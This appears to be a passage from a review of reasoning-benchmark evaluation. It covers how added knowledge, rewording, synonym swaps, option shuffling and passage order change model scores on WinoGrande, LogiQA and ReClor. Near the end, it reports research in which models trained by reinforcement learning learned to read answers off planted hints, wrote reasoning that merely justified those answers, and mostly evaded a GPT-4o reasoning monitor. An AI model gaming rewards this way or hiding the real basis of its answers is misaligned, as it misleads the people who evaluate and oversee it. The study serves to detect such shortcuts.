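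Adding ConceptNet raised accuracy from 64.1% to 67.3%, a gain of 3.2 points, although the paper's text gives 2.8. Accuracy rose on every type of question analysed. Training the system's BERT on ATOMIC before the task lowered overall accuracy to 61.2%, although accuracy rose on questions about what people desire. On DREAM, a dialogue comprehension test, adding ConceptNet barely changed the score (69.8% to 69.6%), while prior training on ATOMIC lowered it to 58.8%. The paper concludes that knowledge helps only when its type matches the question's.

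ConceptNet matches CommonsenseQA unusually closely because the benchmark's questions were built from it. Crowd workers were given a concept and several others linked to it, and wrote a question that only one of the linked concepts answers. A system that retrieves from ConceptNet can therefore find the links a question came from. For example, one question asks where a revolving door serves as a security measure, and the options are a bank, a library, a department store, a mall and New York. ConceptNet links revolving doors to all five, and only its link between banks and security singles out the bank. The accuracy gain from adding ConceptNet may therefore come partly from knowledge and partly from access to the question's source.

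*How Additional Knowledge can Improve Natural Language Commonsense Question Answering?* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) sorts collections of outside knowledge by how closely they relate to a test. On one test, which asks for the most likely explanation of two events, RoBERTa scored 86.7% with the stories the questions came from and 85.0% with text that was only related.

For PIQA, a two-option test about physical tasks, Mitra and colleagues used WikiHow as the outside source. Their system retrieved 50 sentences for each option, reranked them, and kept the best ten. BERT's accuracy rose from 69.23% to 72.28%, but the stronger RoBERTa's fell from 79.40% to 78.24%. Mitra and colleagues think RoBERTa already had more useful knowledge from pre-training and the retrieved text distracted it. They didn't test that explanation, which would have required a run with unrelated sentences of the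 same length.

Some retrieved text seems unlikely to help a model answer the question. One question asks how to soothe a burnt tongue, with salt and sugar as the options, and the retrieved guide recommends menthol chewing gum. Another asks what to drink wine from without a wine glass, and the retrieved text is a guide to serving foie gras. For BERT, the added text corrected 359 PIQA answers but turned 166 correct answers into wrong ones, about one for every two it corrected. The net effect was still clearly positive (z ≈ 8.4).

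Better collections have made retrieval more likely to raise accuracy. Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, built a collection of 380 billion words from web pages, books, textbooks, papers and forums. They removed paragraphs that closely matched a benchmark question, so that retrieval couldn't find the question along with its answer. Three retrieved passages raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on AGI Eval, a set of exam questions, from 56.2% to 60.2%. Passages from Wikipedia alone lowered it to 54.6%.

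AGI Eval includes questions from the LSAT, one of the sources of ReClor. A gain from retrieval on those questions would be interesting, because an LSAT logic question is meant to be answerable from its passage. But AGI Eval also includes other exams, and the overall score doesn't show on which questions accuracy improved.

### The few direct tests on WinoGrande and LogiQA

Experiments that insert retrieved facts into LogiQA or ReClor questions are hard to find, and there are few on WinoGrande. Oltramari, Francis and colleagues (2022) come closest in *Generalizable Neuro-symbolic Systems for Commonsense Question Answering*, though they added the knowledge through training rather than in the question. They converted ConceptNet, ATOMIC and other collections into multiple-choice questions, trained RoBERTa on these, and tested it on five commonsense benchmarks without training it on any of them.

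| Benchmark | RoBERTa before | After training on the combined collections |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 45.0% | 67.4% |
| Social IQa | 47.3% | 63.2% |
| PIQA | 67.6% | 72.4% |
| WinoGrande | 57.5% | 60.9% |

Accuracy rose by only 3.4 points on WinoGrande, but by 22 and 16 points on the two benchmarks whose creators drew on ConceptNet and ATOMIC. On a fifth benchmark, which is about explaining two events, it rose from 65.5% to 70.5%. The same model scores 79.3% on WinoGrande after ordinary fine-tuning. ConceptNet and ATOMIC may lack the facts needed for WinoGrande, since a link between two concepts seldom shows which of two people had less time to get ready. Some of the gain on every benchmark may come from practice with multiple-choice questions.

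The only evidence for LogiQA is a comparison by Liu and colleagues, who fine-tuned RoBERTa on the commonsense benchmark Cosmos QA before fine-tuning it on LogiQA. It scored 35.11%, compared with 35.31% for the model trained only on LogiQA. The difference is about two of the 867 test questions, so the extra training brought no gain but did not clearly hurt either. On the development set, the model with the extra training scored higher, 36.44% against 35.85%. Training first on RACE, which had helped a larger RoBERTa on ReClor, gave 35.07%.

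Liu and colleagues take the result as a sign that LogiQA poses different challenges from existing datasets. The result fits the view that common sense doesn't help with LogiQA, but a model that had learned so little of the task might not benefit from anything. GPT-4 can answer many LogiQA 2.0 questions without their passages, which suggests that knowledge can raise scores on this kind of question, at least in a model that has enough of it. A direct test would give a current model each LogiQA question in the four conditions. On a sound logic benchmark, adding relevant facts should produce the same flat result that Liu and colleagues found.

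### What a fall in accuracy means

A fall in accuracy after adding text can have three causes, and the wrong answers help to tell them apart. A model that uses a shortcut errs in a predictable direction. Suppose a tester adds "Supervisors in most companies earn more than their staff" to the salary question. A model that relies on belief should choose "Jack earns more than Mark" more often, because the new sentence makes that answer more believable, though it doesn't prove it. The same model should do better on questions where the believable option is right. These losses and gains could cancel out in the overall score, so the tester should count them separately.

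Distraction lowers accuracy even when the added text favours none of the answer options, as with random documents, and the errors spread over the wrong options. The loss tends to grow with the amount of text, as it did for Qwen-3 1.7B, and should shrink if the tester deletes the text or clearly marks it as unrelated. A distracted model may well be able to do the reasoning, so its score on the original questions can still be a fair measure of that ability.

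The third possibility is that the model's answer reflects a reasonable reading of the question and the answer key is no longer correct. If the added sentence says that supervisors "in this company" always earn more than the people they supervise, then Jack does earn more than Mark, and the salary question has two right options. Replacing "most companies" with "this company" turns background information into a premise. A tester can catch such cases by listing the possible salaries again with the new sentence included, as in the counterexample check. For questions where the possibilities can't be listed, people can answer the altered versions without seeing the key. If they also change their answers, or disagree with one another, the tester should drop the question or state which sentences count as premises before counting the model's answer as an error.

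## Re-testing current models with reworded and rearranged questions

Unlike adding a fact, rewording a question or rearranging its parts should not change the information a model has, so a model that does the intended reasoning should give the same answer to both versions. If the answers differ, the model may have relied on a cue that the change removed, but there are other possible explanations.

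### Where scores stand and how high they can go

Published scores for 2026 models on WinoGrande and LogiQA are scarce. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) reports that its model scored 91.4% on the 1,267 questions of WinoGrande's development set, with an interval of 89.9% to 93.0%. UNICORN had already reached 91.2% on the test set by 2022, where people score 94.0%. When two models each score about 90% on 1,267 questions, a gap smaller than about 2.3 points could plausibly be due to chance, so WinoGrande can hardly rank strong models any more. It can still separate weaker models, whose scores range from near random guessing to about 80%.

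Models have more room to improve on LogiQA. The 21 open models that Ok and Lee (2026) tested in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, which had up to 9 billion parameters, scored between 27.0% and 53.1% on LogiQA. The reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 85.70% on LogiQA 2.0 and, in Liu and colleagues' tests for *GLoRE*, 93.76% on ReClor. RoBERTa's best score on ReClor in 2020 was 65.1%.

The highest score that means anything depends on the answer key. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) describes the usual WinoGrande procedure, which compares each of the model's choices with the choice of a human annotator. If the annotator was wrong, a model that is right loses a mark. Suppose a share *e* of the official answers are wrong and the model's true accuracy is *a*. With two options, its measured score is

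*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

because a model that makes a mistake on a mislabelled question gets credit for it. If 4% of the official answers were wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 95% would score 91.4%, which is Jev's score. A perfect model would score 96%. A model that scored higher than that would have to be reproducing errors in the key, which would point to contamination or to a cue that the errors share with the sound questions.

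No count of wrong official answers in WinoGrande settles the value of *e*. The nearest evidence comes from *WinoWhat*, which checked the development set while rewording it. It removed 82 of the 1,267 questions (6.5%) for faults such as bad grammar or a word association that gives the answer away, and set aside 22 more because one annotator had doubts. Many of these questions may have the right official answer, and some of the faults make a question easier. If a perfect model could only guess on all 82, it would score about 97%. The majority of three workers disagreed with the official answer on 6% of test questions, but these disagreements include mistakes by the workers as well as in the key, so they don't give a firm ceiling either. In LogiQA, at least one official answer, the one to the schooling question, doesn't strictly follow, but there is no count for the rest.

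### What each change takes away

An auditor can choose among several changes, and each one removes something different that a model could have been relying on.

| Change | Example | What it takes away |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "The suitcase can't hold the trophy. The thing that is too large is the ___" | The exact wording, whether the model uses it as a cue or remembers it |
| New names or synonyms | Robert and Samuel become Daniel and Victor | Associations with particular words |
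| Reversed association | "The school bus zoomed by the racecar because it was going so fast" | The help that an association gave to the right answer |
| Shuffled options | The right salary option moves to another letter | A favourite letter, or a remembered one |
| Right option replaced | The right salary option becomes "none of the others" | Picking the best-looking option without checking it |
| Passage moved | The salaries come after the four options | Reading the options with the passage in mind |

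Each of these changes can also damage the question. "None of the others" works for the salary question, where a counterexample rules out each wrong option, but not for a ReClor question that asks which option most weakens an argument. If the tester replaces the strongest option with "none of the others", the second strongest becomes a defensible answer, and the new key is wrong.

### Paraphrasing WinoGrande

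*WinoWhat*, which Gevers, De Marez and colleagues at the University of Antwerp published in July 2025, is the largest rewording test of WinoGrande. Five language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, rewrote each development question so that the blank came at the end. The researchers picked the best version of each question by hand and had to correct 433 of the chosen versions. They then compared how models did on the original and reworded questions.

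They also made two samples of 100 questions to study memorization. One came from the original Winograd schemas, which have been on the web for years, and the other from WinoGrande's test set, whose answers are private. The table shows accuracy before and after rewording.

| Model | WinoGrande development set | WinoGrande test sample | Winograd sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 69% → 58% | 74% → 54% | 86% → 54% |
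| LLaMA 2 70B | 78% → 70% | 79% → 70% | 88% → 66% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74% → 68% | 73% → 64% | 86% → 58% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 66% → 56% | 58% → 57% | 76% → 51% |
| OPT 66B | 69% → 58% | 71% → 52% | 82% → 58% |
| Pythia 12B | 63% → 52% | 61% → 60% | 79% → 49% |

All ten models in the main comparison scored 6 to 12 points lower on the reworded development set. Scores fell on questions requiring every kind of knowledge (physical, social, numerical, spatial and temporal), except that the smallest OPT models improved slightly on spatial and temporal questions.

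Contamination can explain little of these falls. The researchers searched the pre-training data of the two model families that make it public. The Pile, which trained the Pythia models, contained none of the development questions in full. RedPajama, which they treated as the data for LLaMA 1, contained 22, all from academic papers that quoted them. The LLaMA 1 models did not do significantly better on those 22, although an advantage of 15 points could go undetected in so small a group. But 22 questions are only 1.7% of the set, so they can't account for falls of 10 to 12 points. Pythia 12B's score fell by 11 points without any contamination.

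According to figures collected in *WinoWhat*, RedPajama contains 58.2% of the older Winograd schemas and the Pile about 30%. Accuracy fell much more on the Winograd sample, as expected if models had memorized the schemas. But Pythia 12B fell by 30 points there, more than LLaMA 2 70B, so exposure alone doesn't explain which models fell most. An exact search also misses reworded copies, and outsiders can't search the data that companies use in later training stages.

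A bigger problem is that the researchers changed the scoring along with the wording. Testers usually put each option into the blank and calculate the probability the model assigns to the words after it. For the trophy question, they compare the probability of "is too large" after "the trophy" with its probability after "the suitcase", so both calculations are for the same words. In a reworded question nothing follows the blank, so testers have to compare the probability of "trophy" with that of "suitcase". A word that is common, or that the model stores as one piece instead of two, then has an advantage regardless of what the rest of the sentence says. Elazar and colleagues designed their own zero-shot test to avoid this.

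A model that strongly prefers one word gives the same answer to both twins, which moves its score towards 50%, and several of the scores on the reworded questions are close to that. *WinoWhat* presents the new scoring as an improvement because the old one rewards natural continuations, and suggests that the new scoring could explain the drop. That may be right, but it means the experiment measures the effects of new wording and new scoring together.

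Gemma 2 27B's score on WinoGrande depends heavily on the testing method. Google reported 83.7%, but the Antwerp researchers measured 66% on the original wording, below the score of the smaller 9B model. That gap of nearly 18 points is larger than any drop they found on the development set.

Their conclusion that WinoGrande overstates models' reasoning therefore goes further than the data. The data do show that the ten models in the main comparison, none of them trained to reason at length, lost between a quarter and three quarters of their margin above chance when the blank moved and the scoring moved with it. The Pythia results are also suggestive, because accuracy on the original wording rose from 54% to 63% as the models grew, while accuracy on the reworded questions stayed at 52% or 53%.

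### Swapping the words and keeping the sentence

Replacing a few words in a question doesn't move the blank, so the scoring can stay the same. Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026), in *Lexical Popularity*, replaced nouns and verbs with synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. They tested four small, fully open models, so they could count how often each sequence of words occurred in the training data. The synonyms were usually rarer than the words they replaced.

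| Model | WinoGrande, original words | With synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 61.6% | 56.8% |
| OLMo 7B | 69.1% | 62.3% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 60.1% | 54.5% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 60.7% | 56.4% |

Some of the 4-to-7-point drop on WinoGrande may come from questions damaged by the rewording. A Llama model rated 94.67% of a sample of rewritten texts from all the tasks as having the same meaning as the originals. If the other 5% had the opposite answer, OLMo 7B would lose about two points from that alone. The same synonym swaps also lowered its accuracy on choosing the right determiner for a noun ("this dog", "these dogs") from 94.7% to 83.1%, although grammatical agreement doesn't depend on which synonym a writer picks. Ill-fitting replacements probably lower the models' accuracy on every task, and the WinoGrande drop isn't obviously bigger than that general effect.

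Ruzzetti and colleagues also tested for memorization by measuring whether a model could reproduce the second half of a question word for word from the first, and how much more probability it assigned to the question than to slightly altered copies. Neither measure predicted which questions a model got right better than assuming it got them all right. Questions made of common word sequences were up to 20 points easier on PIQA, the test of physical tasks, but not on WinoGrande. The WinoGrande result agrees with the contamination search on that benchmark and suggests that AFLite, or the workers' rules, did limit simple word associations.

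Replacing a word with a synonym weakens the association between a question's wording and the right answer. Han and colleagues ran a harder test in 2024 with a concept-reversed version of the Winograd schemas. According to *WinoWhat*, they changed the options so that each question's wording was more strongly associated with the wrong answer, and models did worse.

As with belief bias, if a model answers a share *b* of the questions by association alone, its accuracy falls by *b* when the association switches from favouring the right answer to favouring the wrong one. The original schemas were supposed to have no strong association either way, so the model would guess on those questions and get about half of them right. Its accuracy would therefore fall by only about half of *b* when the questions are changed so that the association favours the wrong answer.

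Swapping the two parties takes less work. "The delivery truck zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast" becomes "The school bus zoomed by the delivery truck because it was going so fast", and the correct answer changes from the truck to the bus. A model that picks the truck regardless of word order will give the same answer both times. Trichelair and colleagues swapped the parties in the schemas that allow it, and accuracy also fell on those.

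### Shuffling the options

Shuffling the answer options can leave a model's overall accuracy unchanged even if the model favours one letter. Suppose a model picks option A on a share *c* of four-option questions regardless of their content, and answers the rest with accuracy *r*. It scores *c* + (1 − *c*)*r* on questions where A is right and (1 − *c*)*r* on the others. If the right answers are spread evenly over the letters, its overall accuracy is *c*/4 + (1 − *c*)*r* both before and after shuffling, so comparing the two totals would not reveal the preference for A. To detect it, the tester has to report accuracy separately for each position of the right answer, or ask each question four times, with the right option in a different position each time, and give credit only when all four answers are right, as in group scoring.

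Shuffling the answer options lowers a model's total score if the model has memorized the letters of the correct answers, or if the answer key favours one letter and the model learned to favour it too during fine-tuning. Shuffling is an easy control for both because it leaves the wording of the options unchanged. It also can't make a question harder, unless the options refer to each other, as in "both A and B".

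Replacing the right option is more informative and more likely to mislead. *Evaluating the Rationale Understanding of Critical Reasoning in Logical Reading Comprehension* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2023) used "None of the above choices" as an option in 1,102 questions derived from ReClor, and it was the right answer in 222 of them. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of the time, got 32.0% of those 222 right, compared with about 70% when the phrase was a wrong option.

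The model's accuracy also depended on the solved examples in the prompt. It was 40.9% when they included one where the phrase was correct, and 13.7% otherwise.

A lower score after this change can therefore mean that the model has learned to avoid the phrase, which is often a filler option in ordinary exams. To control for this, a tester can add the phrase as a wrong option to other questions and show the model one solved example where it is right. The salary question is then a good test, because its most believable remaining option is wrong.

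### Moving the passage

Ok and Lee gave each model the passage, question and options in that order, then again with the passage moved to the end. Both prompts contain the same words, but average accuracy on 651 LogiQA questions dropped from 39.1% to 32.9%. Several of the 21 models scored near chance in both orders, so their accuracy could not fall much. The more accurate models dropped the most. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, fell from 53.1% to 39.8%. Across LogiQA, a science test and two sets of reading questions, accuracy fell by an average of 14.7 points.

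This happens because the models process text from left to right, so the internal representation of each word can draw only on the words before it. When the options come first, the model encodes them without information from the passage and can compare the two only at the last step, when it produces its answer. Ok and Lee tested this by intervening inside the models. When they kept the normal order but blocked the options from drawing on the passage, LogiQA accuracy fell to 30.5%. When they kept the options first but repeated them after the passage, accuracy rose from 32.9% to 35.6%.

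Among the other designs tested, BERT and its relatives, which read in both directions, showed no gap. But they hadn't been fine-tuned and averaged about 21%, below chance, so they had no real accuracy to lose. Google's Flan-T5 also reads its whole input in both directions, and it is better evidence because its larger versions averaged about 75%. Those versions lost only one to two points.

The models did about as well with the passage last as with no passage. Putting the passage last is therefore close to an accidental partial-input test, and the score will mostly reflect what models can infer from the options. The effect of order has little to do with cues in the benchmark, but it means that two LogiQA scores are comparable only if the prompts had the same order.

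The effect also appears in larger models. Gemini 3 Flash, with its reasoning mode off, averaged 87.4% with the passage first and 75.5% with it last. Asking it to work step by step cut the gap from 11.8 points to 2.0, presumably because the steps it writes come after both the passage and the options and can draw on them.

Moving the passage also lowered scores more when the right answer was A (22.4 points) than when it was D (9.9 points). Ok and Lee attribute the smaller drop for D to its being closest to the passage. Models that default to D when they can't use the passage would produce the same pattern. Counting how often each model chose D would show which explanation is right.

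### Right answers and right reasons

All of these changes test only a model's answers. Kawabata and Sugawara tested whether a model that answers a ReClor question can also identify why each option is right or wrong. They paid workers to write a reason for every option in a set of ReClor questions, and had InstructGPT turn each option into a subquestion about its reason. For the wrong option "It confuses probability and certainty", the subquestion asks what shows that the argument doesn't make that mistake. The resulting dataset, RULE, has 943 main questions and 3,003 subquestions. All the subquestions of a main question share the same four reasons as options, so a model can't work out the answers from the options alone.

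| | Main questions | Why the right option is right | Why a wrong option is wrong | Everything right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned on ReClor | 66.0% | 56.1% | 25.0% | 2.4% |
| InstructGPT | 71.8% | 88.4% | 57.1% | 18.2% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 80.3% | 90.0% | 49.4% | 17.7% |
| People | 91.5% | 93.0% | 78.9% | 52.9% |

The last column gives credit only when a model answers the main question and all its subquestions correctly. InstructGPT's 18.2% looks damning, but most of it is the arithmetic of getting several questions right in a row. It got 65.3% of all subquestions right, and there are 3.18 per main question on average. If its answers were independent of one another, it would get everything right in about

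0.718 × 0.653^3.18 ≈ 18.5%

of cases. The same calculation gives about 50% for people, close to their 52.9%. The combined score therefore adds little to the separate ones.

The gap between the two kinds of subquestion is stronger evidence. Models identified why the right option was right nearly as often as people did, but often failed to identify why the wrong options were wrong. The questions about wrong options contain awkward negatives, so Kawabata and Sugawara ran a version without the question text, in which InstructGPT only had to match an option with its reason. It scored 89.7% for right options and 31.5% for wrong ones, so the negatives weren't the cause of the gap. DeBERTa's results fit the shortcut explanation best. After fine-tuning on ReClor, it answered two thirds of the main questions correctly but scored at chance on questions about why the wrong options were wrong.

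These models date from 2023 or earlier. Newer models write out long reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning can be a justification for an answer that came from somewhere else. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, set this up deliberately with two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B. In one condition, the prompt began "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is", followed by the right answer. In another, they used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, to train the model on mathematics problems whose question number was always the answer. The model learned to read off the number. Its rewards rose sharply during training, but it failed when the researchers removed the hint or made it misleading.

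They counted an answer as a shortcut if it was right with the hint and wrong without it. GPT-4o was poor at spotting these cases from the written reasoning. On mathematics, its F1 score was 0.60 to 0.64 for Qwen2.5-3B. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are real with the share of real cases flagged, and 1 is perfect. Models that used a hint tended to be confident in the answer long before their reasoning reached it, and this was a better signal. A detector based on it scored 0.73 with the professor's hint and about 0.90 in the two conditions where training had taught the shortcut. It was much weaker on programming problems with the professor's hint, at 0.63.

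If a shortcut is defined as answering correctly with a hint and incorrectly without it, each problem needs repeated attempts. A model that ignores the hint and solves a problem half the time will show this pattern by chance in a quarter of cases. The experiments also show that a model can be trained to use planted hints, but not that it uses the cues in LogiQA. Testers can still apply the method there by adding a hint that points to a wrong option and counting how often the model switches to that option.

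Another way to test written reasoning is to replace it with reasoning from a different question, as *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) did with questions from MMLU, a test of academic subjects. Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 62.8% to 43.4%, so its written steps did affect its answers. The same swap barely changed the accuracy of a version trained to reason in hidden numbers instead of words, a method called COCONUT. It scored 60.9% before the swap and 61.0% after, so its right answers didn't come from the content of those hidden steps. The paper also reports that such models consistently exploited planted cues.

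### Telling the explanations apart

A model may do worse on a changed question because the change removed a cue the model relied on, because the model had memorized the original, or because the new question is harder or ambiguous. These explanations imply different results on other tests, so a tester can check for them.

| Explanation | What else should happen | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Lost cue | Errors move to the option the cue now favours | Reword some questions so that the cue stays, and others so that it goes |
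| Memorized question | Little or no fall on questions the model can't have seen | Make the same change to new or private questions |
| Harder or ambiguous question | People do worse or disagree more | Have people answer both versions without seeing the key |

The private sample in *WinoWhat* is a control of the second kind. LLaMA 2 70B's score fell by 9 points on it, about as much as on the public development questions, which is evidence against memorization. But the sample has only 100 questions, so a fall of less than about 12 points would not stand out from chance when comparing only the two total scores. Nine of the ten main models did worse on this sample, but they all answered the same 100 questions, so their results are far from independent.

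No one measured how well people do on the reworded WinoGrande questions. Three annotators checked 100 of them for grammar and for the position of the blank, and all three accepted 85%. If the other 15% were so poor that models could only guess, bad rewording would account for about four of the eight points that LLaMA 2 70B lost.

*LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) uses precautions that take less work, on the school science questions of ARC. One model reworded each question and a model from another family answered it, so that no model was tested on its own style of writing. The answer options kept their exact wording. The program rejected rewordings that were empty, unchanged or much too short, and after three failures it used the original question. Accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points for two models with 7 billion parameters. However, a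 manual check found that some rewordings had added or dropped information, which the automatic checks couldn't catch. Some answers also changed from wrong to right, which doesn't show up if only the total is reported.

Rewording a question can also change its correct answer unnoticed. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested whether models take "not" as a sign of contradiction by adding remarks such as "and green is not red" to the second sentence of natural language inference pairs. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. The remarks were meant to be always true, so that the answers would stay the same, but one was "and history never change", and none of them follows from the first sentence of the pair. A model judging strictly by that sentence could reasonably answer "neutral" where the key has "entailment". Wrong answers of "contradiction" would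 therefore suggest that the negation misled the model, while wrong answers of "neutral" would suggest a problem with the answer key.

Chance is the last thing to rule out. When the same model answers both versions, what counts is the share *d* of the *n* questions on which it goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. By McNemar's test, the fall has to exceed about

1.96 × √(*d* / *n*)

to be significant at the 5% level. For 1,267 questions that gives the following thresholds.

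| Questions whose result changes | Smallest significant fall |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 points |
| 10% | 1.7 points |
| 20% | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 3.0 points |

Most papers publish only the total scores on the original and reworded questions. If these are treated as separate samples, a fall from around 75% must exceed about 3.4 points to be statistically significant. This threshold is cautious because it ignores the pairing between questions. The falls of 6 to 12 points on the reworded development set are well above it, and the synonym results for all four models also exceed it, though some may be borderline. Pythia 1B's fall in *WinoWhat*, from 54% to 53%, is too small to be significant. On LogiQA's 651 questions, with scores around 40%, the threshold is about 5 points.

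A statistically significant fall in accuracy would probably recur with other questions of the same kind, reworded in the same way, but a different rewording might give a different fall. It therefore helps to write several versions of each question and report the spread of results. Models that sample their answers also change some of them when the same question is repeated. Running the original questions twice measures how often this happens, and only changes beyond that rate can be attributed to the rewording.
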